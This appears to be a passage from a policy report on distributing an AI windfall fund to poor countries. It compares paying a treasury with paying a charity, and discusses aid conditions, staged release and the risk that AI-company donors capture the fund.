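A ring-fenced fund is secure only while the government has reasons to leave it alone. Around 2000 the World Bank helped finance a pipeline for Chad's oil, on condition that Chad spend most of the revenue on needs such as health and education and save a tenth for future generations. Chad wrote these terms into law. Once the oil money was coming in, the government scrapped the savings fund and added security to the spending priorities. The Bank suspended its loans and then accepted a compromise. In 2008 Chad repaid the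 Bank early, and the arrangement ended.

Kazakhstan offers a more encouraging example. In 2007 the American, Swiss and Kazakh governments agreed to put about $84 million that American prosecutors had linked to bribes for Kazakh officials into a new foundation called BOTA. Two foreign nonprofits ran the foundation under the World Bank's supervision, and it gave cash and other help to more than 200,000 poor children and young people before closing in 2014. It worked partly because the Kazakh government agreed to it. A government that objects can refuse visas, close bank accounts or arrest staff.

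One good argument against bypassing the state is that it draws away skilled staff. If a charity hires a health ministry's best accountant at three times her salary, its own programme improves but the ministry gets worse, which makes the next donor even less willing to work through the ministry. Bypassing can also spare a government the blame for bad services, but it may harm people's trust in the state less than critics fear. In a survey experiment in India by Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters (2015), telling people that foreign donors had paid for a health programme did little to change their opinion of their own government.

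The argument about voters depends on whether people can vote their government out. A foreign trust that insists on paying cash overrides the voters' choice if they have just elected a government that promised to build clinics, but there isn't much of a choice to override if a dictator has ruled for 30 years.

People's own preferences don't settle whether a global AI fund should pay out cash or support public services. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries that the project ran with the Windfall Trust. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. But 67 per cent wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, while 9 per cent wanted it to provide government grants or better public services. The most common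 worry about such a fund was corruption, which almost half mentioned. The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. The respondents were mostly young people with internet access, so they don't represent the people a global fund would help first.

### Sending $1 billion by two routes

Suppose a fund has $1 billion for poor people in one country. It can pay the treasury, which runs a cash programme, or hire a charity to send money to people's phones. The table uses invented running costs and assumes that national leaders divert 7.5 per cent of what the treasury gets, as in the World Bank study. It also assumes that local officials take 20 per cent of what is left after running costs, close to the 18 per cent that went missing from Andhra Pradesh's job scheme when it used smartcards, and that the charity loses 1 per cent to fraud.

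| | Through the treasury | Through the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted by national leaders | $75 million | Nothing |
| Running costs | $30 million | $150 million |
| Lost on the way to recipients | $179 million | $8.5 million |
| Reaches recipients | $716 million | $841.5 million |

The charity delivers about $125 million more than the treasury, even though it costs five times as much to run. It would still deliver more if national leaders stole nothing, or if the charity lost 13 per cent to fraud, as in South Kivu. The treasury would deliver more only if the charity's running costs reached about 28 per cent.

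The result depends most on how much local officials take. The two routes would deliver the same amount if officials took 6 per cent instead of 20. Roughly 6 per cent went missing from Andhra Pradesh's pensions before the smartcards. At 3 per cent, about the level with the cards, the treasury would deliver $868 million, more than the charity. So if a country already pays a simple pension that reliably reaches people, a global fund should probably add to it, even if some of the country's leaders are corrupt. The fund can check whether the pension reaches people by asking a few thousand pensioners what they received, which costs very little compared with $1 billion.

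Under either route, a government that sees foreign money reaching its poor can cut its own spending on them and use the savings elsewhere, which the table doesn't account for. If it cut $200 million, people would be only $641.5 million better off through the charity, and the leaders would have $200 million to spend on the army or on themselves, even though the charity's money bypasses the treasury. The fund could require the government to maintain its own spending, but it would need reliable budget figures to check.

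The charity's 1 per cent figure may also be too low for a programme this large. GiveDirectly delivered $144 million worldwide in 2022. To spend $1 billion in a year, it would have to grow about sevenfold and hire many new staff, with less time to vet them.

### Conditions and staged release

Conditions work only while the recipient government needs the money. Chad's government could ignore the World Bank once it had oil revenue, and a government with gold or a rival donor is in a similar position. Modest conditions that the donor can check for itself are more likely to last. For example, a fund could insist that each payment is published, that its own auditors can visit, and that it can call the people being paid without officials present.

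Donors may also want other things from a government. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States use AI benefits to persuade countries to join a coalition for safe AI development. That might make the world safer, but it would make theft harder to punish. A donor that needs a president's signature on a safety agreement has a reason to overlook theft by his relatives. During the Cold War, the United States kept supporting Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, because he was an ally, even though he was widely known to be looting the country. It would be safer to pay for safety cooperation from a separate budget, so that auditors of the poverty fund never have to consider whether reporting a theft would endanger a safety agreement.

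Releasing money in stages limits how much a thief can take before anyone notices. If a fund pays out $1 billion evenly over a year and takes five months to discover a fraud, as GiveDirectly did, about $417 million will have gone out by then. If it starts with 5 per cent of the villages, the amount falls to about $21 million. GiveDirectly restarted its Congolese programme this way in February 2024. It enrolled one village and confirmed that the money had arrived before moving on to others. Its internal auditors checked each village before the first payment.

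This caution leaves families waiting for their money. The programme had already been on hold for about a year, and GiveDirectly didn't expect to be paying all the families again until December 2024. A fund can shorten the delay by deciding in advance how it will respond to fraud. It could keep paying people whose accounts it has checked, and suspend only the staff and villages in doubt.

### When the donor captures the fund

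Companies that give money may also steer it towards themselves. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving companies some influence over the spending, since they might not sign otherwise. The trust they propose for all living people could even offer the donor "a lucrative buyout", which would return some of the money to the company's shareholders. This is an understandable way to persuade companies to sign, but the trustees would be buying from the company that finances them and would find it awkward to argue about the price.

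Another of their designs would spend the money on AI projects for the UN's development goals, so the fund would need to buy a lot of AI. They recognise that the public might dislike seeing the fund pay its own donor. They suggest letting the company donate its products and subtract the value from what it owes, though they admit this is economically the same. As a safeguard, the company could donate products only when a project asked for them.

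That safeguard doesn't determine how donated access is priced. Suppose a company owes $100 million and instead donates access to its AI model that it lists at $100 million. If providing the access costs the company $30 million, it saves $70 million and gains users across the country who may later have to pay. Rich governments have long done something similar by requiring poor countries to spend aid on the donor's exports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that this typically raises the cost of what the recipients buy by 15 to 30 per cent.

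A charity can also depend on its donor. Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI's foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with disruption from AI, including job losses. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and when it made the commitment, most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Nothing suggests that it has favoured OpenAI's products. But if it pays to retrain workers, it will have to choose whether to train them on OpenAI's software or a competitor's, and its shares gain value if it chooses OpenAI's.

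A global fund can avoid most of this by accepting only cash and letting recipients choose their own suppliers. If it takes donated products, it should value them at what they cost the company to provide, and people with no stake in the company should decide whether a cheaper competitor's product would be good enough.
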